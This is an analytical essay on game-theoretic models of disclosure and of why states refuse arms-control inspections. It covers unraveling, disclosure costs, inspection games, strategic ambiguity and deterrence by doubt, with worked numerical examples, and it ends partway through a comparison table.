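Verrecchia wrote in *Essays on Disclosure* (2001) that research on disclosure had no unifying theory. In *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu propose one in which each party privately knows both its value and its cost of disclosure. If the cost is the same for everyone, their model reduces to Jovanovic's and Verrecchia's. If the cost is either zero or infinite, it reduces to Dye's, because a party without evidence is like one with an infinite cost of disclosure.

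They show that a positive cost does not always prevent full disclosure. With the worst possible value set at zero, full disclosure is an equilibrium if and only if no party's cost exceeds its value. Under that condition, if the accuser assumes the worst about any silent party, every party does at least as well by disclosing. The $2c$ example does not meet the condition, since a party with a record of 0.05 would face a cost of 0.1 to prove it.

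Even when full disclosure is an equilibrium, there may be others in which some parties stay silent. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example with a fixed disclosure cost and three equilibria, in each of which observers rate silence differently. In the middle one, raising the cost leads to more disclosure. The same happens in the unstable equilibrium of the violation model. If $S/C$ starts at 1.5 and compliant parties' costs rise by a fifth, the share of compliant parties that refuse in that equilibrium falls from 25% to about 10%.

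One way to choose among equilibria is to check whether a silent party could credibly propose a different reading of its silence. In the violation model, with $S/C$ at 1.5, a party facing the harsh reading might argue that it is refusing because disclosure is costly, and that the accuser should put the probability of violation at one third. This reading would benefit violators and compliant parties with costs above $0.5C$. Exactly one third of that group are violators, so the proposal is consistent. The test always selects the most lenient equilibrium, so it selects full disclosure only when there is no other equilibrium.

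That result supports leniency less than it may appear to. The test assumes that the accuser will accept any consistent proposal from the party it suspects. Smith shows that every type of company does at least as well in the equilibrium with more silence, but his comparison leaves out the people who must interpret the silence. An accuser that wants to catch violators has good reason to reject the proposal and announce in advance that it will treat refusal as guilt.

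Every party may also disclose, despite the cost, when extremely bad cases are common enough. In the $2c$ example, parties just above the bottom are so close to the worst that they gain almost nothing by proving they are better. Bertomeu and colleagues consider a distribution with no worst case, in which very bad values are much more common than under a bell curve. However bad a party's value is, the average among those below it is a full unit worse. Every party therefore prefers to disclose if disclosure costs less than one unit, but over half stay silent if it costs slightly more than one.

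The opposite happens when the worst types differ very little. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) studies parties that can pay to certify how recent their information is. Once information is old enough, a little more age hardly reduces its value. If there is no limit to how old it can be, any positive cost of certification prevents full disclosure. For arms control, this suggests that cost is a weaker excuse for silence when the accuser fears a few catastrophic violations than when it is trying to tell minor ones apart.

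Errors in reading the evidence can also restore unraveling. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models a company that pays to release a truthful report, which investors misread to some random degree. A company with a poor report may be mistaken for a better one, which makes disclosure more attractive. If the cost is small, every company discloses. At higher costs there are two equilibria, and in the one with more disclosure, raising the cost increases disclosure further. If inspectors make similar mistakes, more violators may agree to an inspection, which makes agreement weaker evidence of compliance.

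Data on company earnings forecasts suggest that disclosure costs vary widely. If every company faced the same cost, none would publish news below a common cut-off, yet companies often publish bad news. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu and colleagues estimate the cost of issuing a forecast from 19,060 annual observations of companies. Measured in standard deviations of earnings surprises, the cost averages about 1.8 but has a standard deviation of about 4.0. Those figures imply that disclosure is a net benefit for about a third of companies.

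When costs vary this much, silence is weak evidence. The estimates imply that silence should lower expected earnings by only about 0.11 standard deviations. They assume that a company's disclosure cost is unrelated to its news, and Bertomeu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate the costs from the data without this assumption. The same difficulty arises in arms control, where a state with a secret weapons programme may also have a larger number of legitimate secrets to protect.

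### When the accuser would use the answer

The cost of disclosure may depend on how others would react to the information, rather than being fixed for each party. Smith describes a 1990 model by Darrough and Stoughton in which a company's good news may attract a new competitor. The company discloses if the competitor is likely to enter the market anyway, but may stay silent if the competitor's decision depends on the news. By the same logic, fear of an enemy best explains a state's secrecy when disclosure could change what the enemy does.

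The accuser itself may exploit the information. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies cases in which disclosure is free and reliable but the receiver then makes an offer. A buyer who proves exactly what a product is worth to her gives the seller a reason to charge that amount, which leaves her with no gain from the purchase.

Suppose that buyers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the seller has no production costs. A seller who knows nothing about a particular buyer charges 0.5. A buyer who values the product at 0.8 gains 0.3 by staying silent and nothing by revealing her valuation. No buyer does strictly better by revealing her exact valuation, so unraveling never starts. Partial disclosure can still help. If buyers with valuations below 0.5 prove only that fact, the seller charges them 0.25, and a buyer who values the product at 0.4 gains 0.15.

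Ali and colleagues apply the same reasoning to political bargaining. Suppose one side proposes a policy and wants the highest number it can get, the other side can veto it, and the status quo is 0. If the ideal policy for the side with the veto is 3, it will accept anything up to 6, which is as far above its ideal as the status quo is below it. If it reveals its ideal, the proposer will offer 6, which leaves the side with the veto no better off than having no deal.

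Their main result is that almost any outcome can be an equilibrium in such settings, from full disclosure to complete silence. More precisely, voluntary disclosure can come arbitrarily close to any pair of payoffs that the two sides could get if someone designed in advance what the receiver would learn. This holds if the sender never strictly gains by revealing everything and some technical conditions are met. A refusal then need not be bad news about the party that refuses.

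Staying silent in a negotiation can still mean losing the deal. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) models an inventor who needs an investor. The investor will not pay without learning about the invention, but can then renegotiate and take much of its value. A state that wants relief from sanctions may face a similar dilemma if revealing what it has would weaken its position in the talks.

This excuse covers only information that the accuser could use in bargaining. It could explain why a compliant state hid the size of a uranium stockpile it hoped to trade away. It would not explain why a state refused to prove it had no secret weapons plant, unless the state was winning concessions because the accuser was unsure whether such a plant existed.

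## When inspection exposes military secrets

In the simplest inspection game, a party chooses whether to comply or violate, and an inspector chooses whether to inspect, without either seeing the other's choice. The party cannot refuse an inspection. Suppose that an inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and always catches a violation in time to prevent harm. The table gives invented payoffs, the party's first and the inspector's second.

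| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Party complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Party violates | −4, −1 | 1, −10 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the party complies, and the inspections become a waste of money. If the inspector stops, the party violates, and inspecting becomes worthwhile again. In equilibrium each side therefore acts at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent. If $q$ is the probability of inspection and $p$ the probability of violation,

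$$(1-q)\times 1 - q\times 4 = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 10\,p = 1$$

so the inspector inspects 20% of the time and the party violates 10% of the time. Doubling the party's penalty to 8 cuts the inspection rate to 11% but leaves the violation rate at 10%, because the violation rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs. Better inspections do help. If an inspection caught only half of all violations, the party would violate 20% of the time.

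Applied versions model the chance of detection in more detail. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (2016) simulates that chance for each pair of strategies, weights it by the quantity and quality of the material the violator obtains, and repeats the game until neither side can do better. Memos from the Stanton Foundation describe a similar tool for enrichment and reprocessing plants. In that tool, the inspector can raise the chance of detection by visiting more often or sending a larger team.

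In the basic game, the party cannot refuse an inspection, so the game cannot show what a refusal means. Three models add the option to refuse and a reason a party might do so.

### Open enough to reassure, closed enough to be safe

Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* models an accuser and a party that bargain over many periods. In each period, the accuser either makes a peaceful offer or takes costly action, which could be war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The party decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in weapons.

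An investment succeeds with a small probability $\lambda$, and success becomes public immediately. If the party is closed, the accuser has only its own spies and satellites, which detect an investment with probability $\tau_c$. If the party is open, inspectors raise that probability to $\tau_o$. The accuser can miss an investment but never detects one that did not happen.

Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it, so allowing the inspection can give the accuser an advantage over the inspected party in a war.

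In a deal, the party refrains from arming and the accuser gives it better terms in return. Coe and Vaynman's transparency requirement is that monitoring must be good enough to make cheating unattractive. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, it is

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G - k$$

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, where $G$ is the benefit of having the weapon rather than being punished and $k$ is the cost of trying to get it. $S$ is the surplus that both sides gain by avoiding weapons and war. The party risks losing that surplus if its cheating becomes known, either because it is detected or because it succeeds.

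Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1, $G$ is 60, $k$ is 1 and $S$ is 10. Then the temptation is 5, and the accuser must detect at least 44% of investments. If its own intelligence detects only 30%, a deal needs inspections.

Security requires that the accuser not learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. Suppose, with everything else fixed, that the deal is worth at most 50 to the accuser and attacking a closed party is worth 40. If each extra percentage point of detection makes an attack worth 0.5 more, the party can safely allow detection of up to 50%, and any level between 44% and 50% supports a deal. If each point adds 1 instead, the safe limit is 40%. That is below the 44% a deal needs, so no level of monitoring satisfies both requirements, even though both sides would be better off with a deal.

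If openness did not affect the military balance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and even if monitoring were imperfect. Coe and Vaynman therefore trace the failure to reach a deal to the accuser's inability to promise that it will not exploit what it sees.

The severity of the trade-off depends on the weapon and the state. Plants that produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, are large, few and slow. Turning that material into a weapon takes little space and can pass for conventional explosives testing, so inspectors checking for it would need access to many military bases. Inspection is also riskier for a state when its army runs the relevant sites than when civilian firms own them.

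This is a weaker defence of refusal than it first appears, because without a deal the party in the model both stays closed and arms. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman point out that it stays closed to preserve its chances in a conflict, not to hide the arming, which the accuser already knows will happen. The accuser therefore learns nothing new from the refusal, but a party that refuses in this model is not innocent.

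### What governments feared inspectors would see

The Washington and London naval treaties limited the great powers' large warships between the world wars, but neither provided for inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" on numbers of ships and gun sizes.

Armies and air forces were harder to count. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, and conscription gave states reserves they could mobilise quickly. Inspections could have dealt with this, as the Allies' supervision of German disarmament after 1919 had shown. France insisted on them, but Britain resisted, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low; the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed French security under the Locarno treaty,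 and ministers feared that inspectors would show France how little the guarantee was worth. An observer who took British resistance as a sign of hidden arms would have been wrong, because Britain was trying to hide a shortage.

Coe and Vaynman considered whether governments had instead tried to ban offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. They found little evidence for this in the negotiating records. Governments never agreed on which weapons were offensive, and each tended to call the weapons it relied on defensive.

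The Cold War lets us compare different inspections for the same weapons. In talks on intermediate-range missiles between 1980 and 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, believing the Americans would use them to study its other weapons. American officials eventually concluded they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into American plants working on stealth technology and radar.

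In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed access to a single production facility. They also devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their military was resisting inspection mainly to avoid embarrassment over waste and incompetence. In 1987, the two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which allowed inspections.

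These cases show convincingly that governments worried about what inspectors would learn, but less convincingly how often that worry was decisive. Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races they studied, including the one between Iraq and the United States, account for almost 40% of global arming over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused. The Soviet reversal suggests that a government can sincerely overestimate the danger, or that its military can exaggerate it.

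### Technology with many uses

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which compares arms control with AI monitoring, draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe about why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, by how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology.

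| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since 1970 | Inspection risky, but often unnecessary: warships, combat aircraft |
| Military use hard to recognise | Inspection necessary, but tolerable: nuclear technology | Inspection both necessary and dangerous: cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology |

Inspections expose more when a technology is widely used. A weakness that inspectors find in one drone may exist in others that share its parts. Widely used equipment also tends to be kept near other equipment, which inspectors will see too. A visit to a civilian factory can reveal how many weapons a country could produce in wartime, and it might reveal trade secrets to a foreign competitor.

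Nuclear plants are comparatively isolated from other activities. In 1967, West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but raised no concern about secrets outside the civilian nuclear programme. By the 1980s, satellites, by contrast, were part of both ordinary military operations and commerce. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections to verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons could reveal enough to create an "unacceptable risk".

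A refusal at an enrichment plant should therefore be treated as stronger evidence of cheating than a refusal at a drone factory, unless the plant is a likely target for bombing. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the hardest technologies to control, because military systems will look like civilian ones and have many uses. Daley is slightly more hopeful about monitoring the large computing clusters that train AI models. These are visible industrial installations, but a cluster may also be used for commercial products and intelligence work.

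This approach also complicates one of Coe and Vaynman's Cold War comparisons. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their missiles in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the missiles. In the early 1960s, Soviet military and space rockets shared boosters and launch facilities. By the early 1970s, military rockets were in hardened silos, while space rockets still used large surface launch sites. Both changes made inspections less necessary, and they happened at about the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects in this comparison.

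### An attack on a state that built nothing

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the accuser knows how much openness would harm the party. In *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017), only the party knows this. The party decides secretly whether to build a bomb. If it does not build one, it can prove this by admitting inspectors. If it refuses to admit them, the accuser consults an imperfect intelligence system and decides whether to attack.

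Opening up to inspection does little harm to some parties and great harm to others, for instance because a leader would lose face at home. A party in the second group would rather be bombed than inspected. The table shows the payoffs in the article's numerical example, with the party's payoff first and the accuser's second.

| | Accuser does not attack | Accuser attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Party builds a bomb | 1, 0 | 0, 0.7 |
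| Party does not build, refuses inspection | 0.15, 1 | 0.10, 0.2 |
| Party does not build, admits inspectors | 0.15 minus the cost of inspection, 1 | does not arise |

The party badly wants a bomb, since being left in peace without one is worth only 0.15 to it. The accuser considers a needless attack bad but leaving a bomb alone worse. In the example, inspection greatly lowers the payoff for 90% of parties and lowers it by 0.015 for the rest, and the intelligence system is right 80% of the time.

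A party with little to lose from inspection admits inspectors if that loss is smaller than the loss it expects from a mistaken attack. In the example, such a party has a 50% chance of being attacked if it refuses inspection without building weapons, and it would lose 0.05 in an attack. Its expected loss from refusing is 0.025, which is more than the 0.015 it would lose from inspection, so it admits the inspectors. The equilibrium is separating because the only parties that refuse are those with a lot to lose from inspection.

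A refusal distinguishes high-cost parties from low-cost ones, though, not builders from non-builders. High-cost parties build a bomb 82% of the time, and the 18% that don't build one also refuse. The probability of a bomb is already 74% before the party responds, and a refusal raises it only to 82%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6.

Suppose a high-cost party has built nothing and the intelligence system correctly reports no bomb. Parties that refuse inspection usually build, and the system misses one bomb in five, so the report lowers the probability of a bomb only from 82% to 53%. At 53%, the accuser is indifferent between attacking and holding back. In equilibrium it attacks 37.5% of the time, which is just often enough to leave high-cost parties indifferent about building. The accuser therefore sometimes attacks a state that has no bomb, even though the intelligence was right and both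 sides reasoned correctly.

Better intelligence can prevent this. The middle row of the next table shows the published example, and the other rows apply Jelnov and colleagues' formulas to the same payoffs.

| Accuracy of intelligence | Low-cost party | Probability of a bomb after a refusal | Attacks after a "no bomb" report | Attacks after a "bomb" report | Overall chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
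| 60% | opens up | 63% | 73% | 100% | 78% |
| 80% | opens up | 82% | 37.5% | 100% | 73% |
| 95% | refuses | 6% | 0% | 90% | 9% |

An accuser with very accurate intelligence sometimes holds back even after a report of a bomb. The parties it might accuse know how accurate the intelligence is and therefore seldom build one, so nearly half of such reports are false alarms. The accuser never attacks after an all-clear.

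As accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, parties at first build more often, because the accuser attacks less often after an all-clear and an undetected bomb is more likely to survive. At an accuracy of about 85.7%, the probability of a bomb after a refusal drops from about 87% to 16%. (The article gives the threshold as 81.8%, but its own formula gives the higher figure.) If parties value peace without a bomb highly enough, the accuser is restrained at every level of accuracy.

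Very good intelligence also makes refusals more common. At 95% accuracy, a party that has built nothing runs so little risk of a mistaken attack that even a slightly harmful inspection is not worth accepting. It refuses whether an inspection would do it much harm or little, so the equilibrium is pooling and the accuser learns nothing from the refusal. The party also benefits from the accuser's better information, and Jelnov and colleagues suggest that it might even leak information to the accuser if that would harm it less than an inspection.

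The results depend heavily on the high-cost party, which no threat can sway. Such parties may exist, but an accuser can rarely tell whether it faces one. The model also assumes that the party knows exactly how accurate the accuser's intelligence is and cannot deceive it. A state that overestimated its ability to hide a bomb would build one more often than these figures imply.

### Why punishment has to be moderate

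In Helfstein's model, published in the Nonproliferation Review, proliferators behave differently from other states only if the prior probability of proliferation is high and punishment is moderate.

A simplified example, which doesn't use Helfstein's own equations, shows how this can happen. Suppose that any party that cooperates loses secrets worth 2. If there is a violation, inspectors have a 40% chance of proving it, and the accuser imposes the same penalty for refusing as for a proven violation.

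| Penalty | Compliant party: loss if it cooperates / refuses | Violator: expected loss if it cooperates / refuses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 / 1 | 2.4 / 1 | both refuse |
| 3 | 2 / 3 | 3.2 / 3 | only the violator refuses |
| 10 | 2 / 10 | 6 / 10 | both cooperate |

If the penalty for refusing inspection is very light, compliant parties would rather accept it than reveal their secrets, and if it is very heavy, violators let the inspectors in and hope they find nothing. Refusal identifies violators only when the penalty is between 2 and about 3.3. Inspections that are better at finding violations widen that range, because violators who let inspectors in are more likely to be caught.

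The accuser's prior belief about violations matters because the accuser must be willing to impose the penalty. If violations are rare and every party refuses, a refusal leaves the accuser with little suspicion and no good reason to punish, so compliant parties have no reason to start cooperating. If violations are common, the accuser would punish even when everyone refuses, so compliant parties gain by cooperating to set themselves apart.

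Helfstein compared the model with historical cases, including Iraq, South Korea, South Africa, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, and concluded that they supported it. The comparison is a useful check that the model's patterns occur, but it covers too few countries to show where moderate punishment begins or ends. Governments also had reasons to cooperate that had little to do with punishment. Ukraine and Kazakhstan, for instance, had fragile economies and wanted aid and better relations with the United States.

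### Where the models disagree

The models disagree most about parties that refuse inspection under an extreme threat. In the simplified version of Helfstein's argument, such a threat leads every party, including violators, to accept inspection, so refusals should not occur. Jelnov and colleagues expect parties with much to lose from inspection to keep refusing, whether or not they have built anything. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the threat itself may cause the refusal, because a party that expects an attack has the most to lose by revealing its defences.

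Different reasons for refusing inspection call for different remedies. If a party refuses because the accuser would exploit what it saw, inspections that better protect military secrets should change its answer, as they did in the missile talks of the 1980s. Such inspections would do little to persuade a leader who fears the humiliation of admitting any inspectors. The accuser could learn something about the reason for a refusal by offering them, although a violator would also have reason to reject any inspection that could still detect a violation.

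The effect of better information depends on whether it comes from outside intelligence or from inspections. Coe and Vaynman expect better satellites and spies to make agreements possible without inspections, and in Jelnov and colleagues' model, very accurate intelligence makes attacks rarer. But Daley warns that software that extracts more from inspection data can also reveal more secrets. A party may then offer less access as the accuser's tools improve.

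In Jelnov and colleagues' model, the accuser wants to attack a state that has a bomb and leave alone one that does not, so suspicion endangers an unarmed state. If the accuser were instead afraid to attack a state that might have a bomb, suspicion would protect the unarmed state.

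## Refusal as a way to deter attack

A weak state may refuse inspection so that its enemies suspect it has weapons. An Iraqi general called this "deterrence by doubt", and Saddam Hussein appears to have relied on it. States that do have weapons can also benefit from doubt. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, give the example of Israel, whose silence about its nuclear weapons may deter attackers without provoking sanctions or a regional arms race. If armed and unarmed states are equally likely to refuse, the accuser learns nothing from a refusal.

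A weak country can deter attack by hiding its weakness only if strong countries also keep their strength secret. *How (and When) to Communicate with Enemies* (Sobel 1992) considers two countries in an arms race, each of which would attack if it knew it had more weapons than the other. A failed attack would badly hurt the attacker, so uncertainty may restrain both. But if countries can prove the size of their arsenals, those with large ones will do so to discourage attack. A country that stays silent then looks weak, and by the unraveling argument every country ends up disclosing. One country then attacks in almost all cases, and both are worse off on average than if neither could have proved anything.

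### Weapons that inspectors can verify and intentions that they cannot

Baliga and Sjöström's model explains why an armed state might stay silent. The accuser is a big power with advanced weapons. The inspected party is a small power that starts without them and can try to build them, but may fail.

The party is either normal or "crazy". A normal party wants weapons only for self-defence. A "crazy" party is rational but values having weapons even in peacetime, and it might share them with terrorists. Inspectors never make mistakes and place almost no burden on the party, but they can establish only whether it has weapons, not what it would do with them.

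First, each side privately learns its type. The accuser can then send a message that neither binds it nor directly changes its payoff. The other party decides whether to try to build weapons, finds out whether it has succeeded, and then accepts or refuses inspection. Finally, the accuser decides whether to attack.

The table gives invented payoffs that fit the model, with the party's payoff listed first and the accuser's second. The accuser's gain from attacking an unarmed party is $a$, which only the accuser knows.

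| | Accuser attacks | Accuser does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Party is armed and normal | −2, $a$ − 10 | 0, −4 |
| Party is armed and "crazy" | −2, $a$ − 10 | a small gain, −12 |
| Party is unarmed | −10, $a$ | 0, 0 |

Suppose that 10% of parties are crazy. Leaving an armed party alone then costs the accuser 4.8 on average, while attacking it costs 10 more than attacking an unarmed one. In general, if $c$ is that extra cost, $\tau$ is the share of crazy parties, and $d_z$ and $d_n$ are the costs of leaving armed crazy and normal parties alone, the accuser is an opportunist when

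$$0 < a < c - [\tau d_z + (1-\tau)d_n]$$

In this example, an opportunist is an accuser whose gain from attacking, $a$, is between 0 and 5.2. It attacks a party it knows to be unarmed, but weapons deter it unless it has special reason to think the party is crazy. A dove has a gain below 0 and never attacks an unarmed party. A hawk has a gain above 5.2 and attacks whether or not the party is armed. If $a$ is spread evenly between −4 and 6, 40% of accusers are doves, 52% are opportunists and 8% are hawks.

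### Why neither side of the doubt unravels

Suppose that trying to build weapons costs the party 2 and succeeds half the time. The weapons are worth 8 to a normal party if the accuser attacks and nothing otherwise. When all parties refuse inspection, a normal party is therefore indifferent about trying when the chance of attack, $q$, satisfies

$$0.5 \times 8 \times q = 2$$

so $q$ is 50%. For half of all accusers to attack a party whose weapons they cannot see, normal parties must try to build them about 41% of the time.

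An unarmed party that let inspectors in would raise the chance of attack from 50% to 60%, because every opportunist would attack. An armed party that showed its weapons would raise the chance to 80% if the accuser took the unexpected disclosure as a sign that the party is crazy. Most accusers would rather not fight an armed opponent, but leaving a crazy one alone would lower the accuser's payoff by 12, more than the extra 10 it would lose by fighting an armed opponent, so even some doves would attack. Both armed and unarmed parties therefore refuse inspection, although inspection itself would barely lower their payoffs.

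No party discloses in this equilibrium, so Baliga and Sjöström had to choose what the accuser would believe if one did. They chose the belief most favourable to silence, which is that the disclosing party is crazy. Their reason is that a crazy party gains more from avoiding an attack, because it keeps weapons that it values in peacetime, and so would be more willing than the other type to risk disclosure. They add that the argument might not need this belief if some accusers dislike attacking unarmed states but would attack any armed state as a precaution.

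### Disclosure, ambiguity and a mixture of the two

Baliga and Sjöström find three equilibria and show that, when inspections cost very little, any other equilibrium has practically the same results as one of these.

In the full disclosure equilibrium, the party admits inspectors if it is armed and refuses if it is not. A refusal then proves that the party has no weapons, whereas in the unraveling argument violators are the ones that refuse. It does not prove good behaviour, because every party has tried to build weapons and those that refuse have failed.

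In the full ambiguity equilibrium, no party admits inspectors. The table compares the two using the invented payoffs.

| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal parties that try to build weapons | 100% | 41% |
| All parties that end up armed | 50% | 23% |
| Chance of attack on an armed party | 8% | 50% |
| Chance of attack on an unarmed party | 60% | 50% |
| Overall chance of attack | 34% | 50% |

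If every party had to accept inspection, the effect would be the same as full disclosure, and the share of parties that end up armed would more than double. The accuser cannot credibly promise to leave a party alone once inspectors have shown that it is defenceless, so the party tries to arm before they arrive. By giving up inspections, the accuser in effect commits itself to some restraint. In this example, every type of accuser prefers ambiguity, and the normal party is slightly better off too. But attacks are more frequent under ambiguity, because opportunists can't see which parties are armed, and some attack armed ones. Baliga and Sjöström's case for tolerating refusal is about preventing the spread of weapons, and it shouldn't be read as a general claim that uncertainty prevents attacks.

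In the mixed inspections equilibrium, the accused party's behavior depends on what the accuser says beforehand. A tough message amounts to a demand for inspection, and the accused party responds by trying to build weapons and showing them if it succeeds. After a conciliatory message, it is less likely to try to build weapons, and it refuses inspection.

Accusers with middling gains from attack send the tough message because they would act on the answer. Doves and hawks have already decided what to do, so both send the conciliatory message to discourage the party from arming. If trying to build weapons costs 1.6 instead of 2, about 16% of accusers send the tough message. Normal parties always try to build weapons after a tough message and do so 72% of the time after a conciliatory one. This equilibrium doesn't exist if hawks are too common compared with doves, because a conciliatory message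 then wouldn't reassure the party.

### How much the result depends on the accuser

The case for ambiguity also depends on what the weapons cost. In the example, if trying to build them costs less than about 1.4, normal parties always try, and hiding the result only causes mistaken attacks. Between about 1.4 and 1.8, ambiguity reduces arming, but some opportunists would still rather have inspections. The range in which every type of accuser prefers ambiguity is about 1.8 to 2.2. Above that range, a normal party can remain unarmed even if everyone can see whether it has weapons, and the usual case for inspections holds.

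Two assumptions about the accuser matter even more:

$$\tau d_z + (1-\tau)d_n < c < d_z$$

With the invented payoffs, this is 4.8 < 10 < 12. The first inequality makes opportunists possible. If no accuser wanted to attack a state shown to be unarmed, an unarmed state would have no reason to hide its weakness. Under the second, the accuser would rather fight than leave weapons in the wrong hands. If $d_z$ fell from 12 to 9, showing weapons would always make an attack less likely, and full disclosure would be the only equilibrium.

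The party must also want weapons mainly for defence, since secret weapons bring no prestige. And some normal parties must actually try to build weapons. If none did, accusers would have little reason to fear that a party refusing to disclose was armed, and the bluff would fail.

In *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, Benson and Wen (2012) find that doubt helps in fewer cases. They compare a world where the accuser can see whether a party has armed with one where it cannot. The accuser can attack the party or pay it to disarm. A "motivated" party wants the bomb for its own sake and worries the accuser. A normal party would arm only if it feared attack.

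Suppose that a quarter of parties are motivated, that a bomb costs 0.2 to build, and that a motivated party with a bomb does the accuser 0.5 of harm. The accuser loses 0.4 by attacking an armed party and 0.1 by attacking an unarmed one. Fighting with a bomb is worth 0.4 to a party after its losses in the war. If the accuser cannot see who has armed, it expects to lose 0.125 by holding back and 0.175 by attacking, so it does not attack, and normal parties do not arm. If the accuser can see who has armed, attacking becomes tempting because a party with a bomb is probably motivated. The accuser then attacks armed parties half the time, and about 8% of normal parties arm to protect themselves.

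Ambiguity prevents war in this case, but the accuser and the normal party have the same expected payoffs with or without ambiguity. Only the motivated party, which gets its bomb either way, does better, and only if keeping the bomb is worth more to it than using it in a war. Benson and Wen call this an improvement because nobody is worse off, but it gives the accuser little reason to prefer ambiguity.

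Of the six combinations of circumstances examined, this is the only one in which ambiguity makes war less likely. By contrast, if fighting with a bomb would not repay the cost of building it, a sufficiently worried accuser can deter every party from arming by threatening to attack any party that inspectors catch doing so. Without inspections, the same accuser may end up at war with parties that have all armed in secret.

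Doubt is also of limited use for extracting concessions. In *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen, 2010), a party certain of being paid to disarm would save money by never arming, and the accuser would then have no reason to pay. The accuser therefore pays only some of the time. In the 2012 comparison, it pays more reliably when it can verify what it is paying for.

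### Refusing in the hope of an attack

A state might even refuse because it wants to be attacked. In *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2018) adapt their earlier model of an accuser with imperfect intelligence so that the accused state can be either a Deterrer or a Provocateur. A Deterrer always prefers to avoid attack, but a Provocateur with no bomb prefers an attack to being left alone, because the attack would win it sympathy at home and abroad and discredit the accuser.

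If a Deterrer values peace without a bomb highly enough, it opens its facilities, and only Provocateurs refuse. Refusal then reveals what the party wants, but the accuser still has to rely on intelligence to judge whether the party has a bomb.

In one of their numerical examples, 14% of parties are Provocateurs and intelligence is right 90% of the time. Deterrers place so little value on peace without a bomb that about 98% of them build one. Provocateurs never build one, but they always refuse inspection. After a refusal and a correct report of no bomb, the accuser still sees a 40% chance that there is one, because most parties that refuse are Deterrers with something to hide. It attacks half the time. Overall, the accuser attacks a party without a bomb despite a correct report in about 6% of cases. (The article gives 7.2%, but its formulas give 6.3%.)

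The Provocateur type is most plausible when the expected attack is small. Jelnov and colleagues assume a strike on weapons facilities that leaves the government in power. They suggest that Saddam Hussein's behaviour before the 2003 invasion was consistent with this type. However, that invasion was meant to remove the government, so a ruler would have welcomed it only if he had badly misjudged the accuser.

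As in the earlier model, the accuser wants to attack only if there is a bomb, the reverse of Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist. A state deciding whether to rely on doubt to deter an attack may not know which kind of accuser it faces.

### Silence before an uncertain audience

Research on companies suggests that a cautious party may stay silent when it doesn't know what its audience wants. Bond and Zeng (2022) show in *Silence is safest* that this uncertainty can stop unraveling if the party also dislikes risk. Uncertainty alone is not enough, because the parties that expected to gain most from disclosure would still disclose first and start the unraveling.

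Suppose a company's risk level lies between 0 and 1. Half of investors like risk and would pay a price equal to that level. The others dislike it and would pay 1 minus that level. A company that discloses a level of 0.1 gets either 0.1 or 0.9, depending on the investor. If only companies with very high or very low levels stay silent, both groups expect a level of 0.5 from a silent company, and might pay 0.45 after a discount for the uncertainty. Disclosure brings an average price of 0.5, but a company whose satisfaction rises with the square root of the price prefers a guaranteed 0.45 if its level is below 0.2 or above 0.8. Companies in between disclose.

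Bond and Zeng see this pattern in Luca and Smith's study of business schools, which the laboratory research cited as evidence that weaker schools hide their rankings. Their CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Silence is Safest*, points out that the top schools were the least likely to disclose and mid-ranked schools the most likely.

A state may similarly face one enemy that would exploit weakness and another that would punish strength. By this reasoning, states with no weapons and states with many would refuse inspection, while those with modest capabilities might accept it. The analogy to a company and its investors is loose, because investors offer a price while an enemy may attack. But it shows why a state might refuse inspection even if it has no secret to protect and is not a "crazy" type.

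### Telling doubt apart from guilt and secrecy

A party protecting military secrets objects to what else inspectors might see while looking for an answer, whereas a party that relies on doubt to deter attack objects to them getting the answer at all. The models therefore imply different responses to the same offers, as the table shows.

| | Violator hiding a weapon | Compliant party protecting secrets | Party relying on doubt |
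|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Firm denials | Firm denials | Hints, or denials that leave room for suspicion |
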